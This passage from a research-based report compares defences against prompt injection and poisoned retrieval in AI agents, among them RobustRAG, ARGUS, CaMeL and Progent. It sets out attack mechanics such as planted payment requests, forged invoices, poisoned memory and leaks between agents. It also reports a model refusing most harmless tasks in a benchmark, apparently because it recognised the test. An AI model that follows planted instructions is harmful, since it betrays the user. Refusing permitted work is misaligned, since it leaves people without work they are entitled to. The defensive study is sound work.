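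This holds no matter how the attacker words the passages, because each passage gets only one vote. It offers no protection if the attacker supplies most of the retrieved passages, as PoisonedRAG did in its main tests.

Free-text answers are harder to count than votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG counts keywords across the answers and has the model write a final reply from the common ones. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack, against 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct under any attack within a set limit, which in most of their tests was one planted passage in ten. The system may still answer the other questions correctly under attack, but this isn't guaranteed.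 In tests with actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

With this defence, the model can't easily combine evidence from different groups. In the earlier payroll example, one passage contained the rule that a server's owner approves access, another contained the owner's name, and the model needed both to answer the question. Larger groups make it more likely that such passages end up together, but then a single planted passage spoils more genuine ones. The harness also has to run the model once for every group.

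*PRA-RAG* (2026) takes several overlapping samples of three passages each and combines the results. Its default test has one planted passage among eight, so it too assumes an attacker who controls only a small share of the passages. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for documents that don't contradict one another, and prefers those with better reliability signals, such as a high search rank. This lets one authoritative source outweigh several dubious ones. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank or date because an attacker can manipulate both. Weighting sources by trust is safest where the operator assigns the weights, for instance by ranking a hospital's approved guidelines above uploaded notes.

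### Action: auditing a decision

The remaining defences check what the model tries to do after it has processed planted text. A simple one permits only the tools that the user's request seems to need, so it fails if the attack uses one of those tools. In an example from Weng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill, which contains a planted request for a second payment to another account as a service charge. The agent needs its payment tool to pay the bill, so this defence would not block the second payment.

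Their system, ARGUS, checks the reasons for an action:

1. It records which piece of context led to which action, starting from the user's request.
2. It divides each new document into parts and marks as anomalous any that conflict with the task or make unsupported claims.
3. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, it traces each detail, such as the payee, back to the text that supports it.
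4. If any detail depends on an anomalous part, it asks whether the remaining evidence would justify the action without it.
5. It also checks that the action stays within what the user asked for, and otherwise blocks it and tells the agent what to verify.

Weng and colleagues compared ARGUS with other defences on 320 attacks, using GPT-4o-mini throughout:

| Defence | What it checks | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Tokens used |
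|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.8% | 92.5% | 1.00× |
| ToolFilter | Is the tool on a list drawn up from the request? | 8.8% | 65.0% | 0.81× |
| ACE | Does the action fit a plan made in advance? | 11.6% | 80.0% | 1.26× |
| DRIFT | The same, with updates as the task proceeds | 8.1% | 80.0% | 2.88× |
| MELON | Would the agent do this without the user's request? | 1.6% | 65.0% | 1.27× |
| ARGUS | Does legitimate evidence justify the action? | 3.8% | 87.5% | 1.24× |

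The benchmark has only 40 different harmless tasks, so the gap between 92.5% and 87.5% is two tasks. Under attack, agents with ARGUS completed the user's task 34.1% of the time, slightly less often than agents with no defence. Blocking the attacker's action therefore didn't help agents complete the user's task, and an attacker who only wants to disrupt that task may still succeed.

In an adaptive test, attackers who knew exactly how ARGUS worked rewrote each attack once, and the attacks' success rate rose to 5.9%. That is a good result for ARGUS, but these attackers didn't get hundreds of attempts, as Nasr and colleagues' attackers did. The parts of ARGUS that judge evidence are also language models, so planted text might mislead them. ARGUS was weakest on messages passed between agents, where adaptive attacks succeeded 15% of the time.

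A false fact can get past ARGUS even when its checks work as intended. In one adaptive attack, the only document that gave the payee's account was a forged invoice, so the payment followed correctly from false evidence. Weng and colleagues suggest using signed records and checking facts against a second source.

### CaMeL and information-flow control

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from determining which actions the assistant takes. It uses two models. The planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program. The quarantined model processes emails and other outside text but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program, tracks where every value came from, and applies the operator's rules before each tool call.

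Information-flow control is the more general idea behind this tracking. Every piece of data has a label, and anything the system derives from several pieces gets the label of the least trusted:

$$\ell(y) = \min_i \ell(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ are the inputs that influenced $y$, and $\ell$ is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data. A rule might then require the recipient of any payment to have a label of 1. FIDES, a system from researchers at Microsoft, labels data for both trustworthiness and secrecy, so it can also stop private data from reaching an outsider.

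Consider what CaMeL does with the planted email about forwarding invoices. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the planning model writes a program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them, and displays the result. The planted sentence may distort the summary, but it can't add a step. Weeks later the user asks the assistant to send Harlow, a client, the March invoice, and the program looks roughly like this:

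```
invoice = find_invoice("Harlow", "March")
address = find_address("Harlow")
send_email(address, invoice)
```

The planning model's program has no line that forwards a copy to the attacker, so the attack fails as long as that model never receives the planted preference. CaMeL protects only what passes through its interpreter. If a separate memory system saves the preference when the first session ends and the harness later puts it in the planning model's prompt, the model will treat it as the user's wish and add a fourth line that forwards the copy.

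Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated the same weakness between agents. One CaMeL agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained planted text, and a second put the result into its instructions to a third. The third treated those instructions as coming from its user and emailed the details to an outsider. All three agents followed CaMeL's design correctly. To prevent this, the researchers pass outside data between agents through a separate channel that the planning models can't read. On 949 attacks for each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with it and zero with the separate channel added. A memory system would need a similar channel.

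Now suppose the attacker plants a false fact, writing that Harlow's accounts department has a new address. The program is the same, but if `find_address` takes the address from that email, the invoice goes to the attacker. An operator can prevent this with a rule that invoices may go only to addresses the user has entered. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL's rules can block. The rule will also stop the invoice when Harlow really has moved, so someone will have to check the new address.

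Other false facts are harder to catch. If the user's program pays urgent bills at once but holds others for approval, the attacker can mark a bill urgent to skip approval. A false due date in a summary doesn't break any rule, and CaMeL doesn't try to prevent misleading text.

Narisetty and colleagues report that, in the original tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. Task completion fell further on an industrial maintenance benchmark with several agents, where Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced it by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. The planning model has to write code to handle data it hasn't seen, which stronger models do better.

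### Least privilege and human approval

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that drafts invoices doesn't need to be able to send money. Progent enforces this by checking every tool call against rules about which tools the assistant may use and with what inputs. Its designers reported that it cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0%.

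Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, retested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, slightly less often than the standard attack, so it may have been weak. The agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack with Progent, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls, partly because Progent has a language model write and update the rules. An operator who wrote fixed rules for one narrow job would avoid many of the extra calls, but would have to anticipate everything the job needs.

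Ordinary code can also check what leaves the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. A check in the application's own code examined each reply before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easiest to write when the operator knows which secrets to look for, and it is much less useful against a plausible but wrong dosage.

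Many systems refer difficult cases to the user for approval. This is hard to avoid when untrusted text has to influence the action, as when an assistant adds a meeting requested by email to the user's calendar. Narisetty and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to approval fatigue. If a user approves 90% of requests without looking, they will stop at most a tenth of the attacks that reach them. The harness must also enforce the approval step, because planted text can cause a model to skip it, as it did in the cryptocurrency experiments.

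### Better training or limits outside the model

Those who expect training to make the risk tolerable can point to rapid progress. The strongest attacker, given 150 tries, succeeded in 97% of scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 13% against Gemini 4 Argon. Without CaMeL, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 fixed attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark. A well-trained model also needs no rules from the operator, and it can carry out a request such as "do what Alice asked in her email", which a strict separation of instructions from data would prevent.

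Those who prefer limits outside the model reply that attackers improve too. Gemini 4 Argon had a near-perfect record until the same model was also used as the attacker. Kurakin and colleagues, who work for the company that trains it, conclude that defences should perhaps not rely on hardening the model alone. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A cautious model may also refuse harmless work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, possibly because it recognised the setting as a security test.

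The case for outside limits rests more on their design than on rigorous testing. Narisetty and colleagues note that researchers have evaluated most of these systems on fixed attacks, the method that made the entry defences look strong. An interpreter is harder to attack than a filter because persuasive wording has no effect on it. But an attacker can look for a way to cause harm using only permitted actions, or for a value with the wrong label. CaMeL's designers found two ways to leak information past it.

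The choice depends largely on how much harm a failure would do. A 13% attack success rate after 150 tries may be acceptable for an assistant that drafts replies, but it is far too high for one that can empty an account. For irreversible actions, the evidence favours limits in ordinary code, even if some tasks fail as a result. The smaller losses with CaMeL suggest that fewer tasks fail under those limits when the model is better. Neither approach offers much protection when a person acts on a false statement.

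### Official guidance and the evidence

Government advice leans towards outside limits and human oversight. The main recommendations in the CISA guidance on industrial control and the NCSC post on prompt injection, both described earlier, fare differently against the tests:

| Advice | Source | Test evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that an attacker who reaches the model can use all its tools, and choose the tools accordingly | NCSC | Strong support: adaptive attacks still beat trained models and filters |
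| Test and audit the system continually | CISA and partners | Supported, if the tests include adaptive attacks |
| Keep people in charge of safety | CISA and partners | Sensible, but the experiments above don't measure how often people notice a poisoned recommendation |
| Include AI in incident response plans | CISA and partners | Indirect support: removing planted memories works if someone can find them all |

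The advice on human oversight goes furthest beyond the evidence. An engineer can question a repair that would shut down a pump, but may have no way to tell that the maintenance note behind it is false. The tests suggest that, before approving an action, the person should see exactly what it is, the source of each important detail, and a second record that the assistant couldn't have altered.
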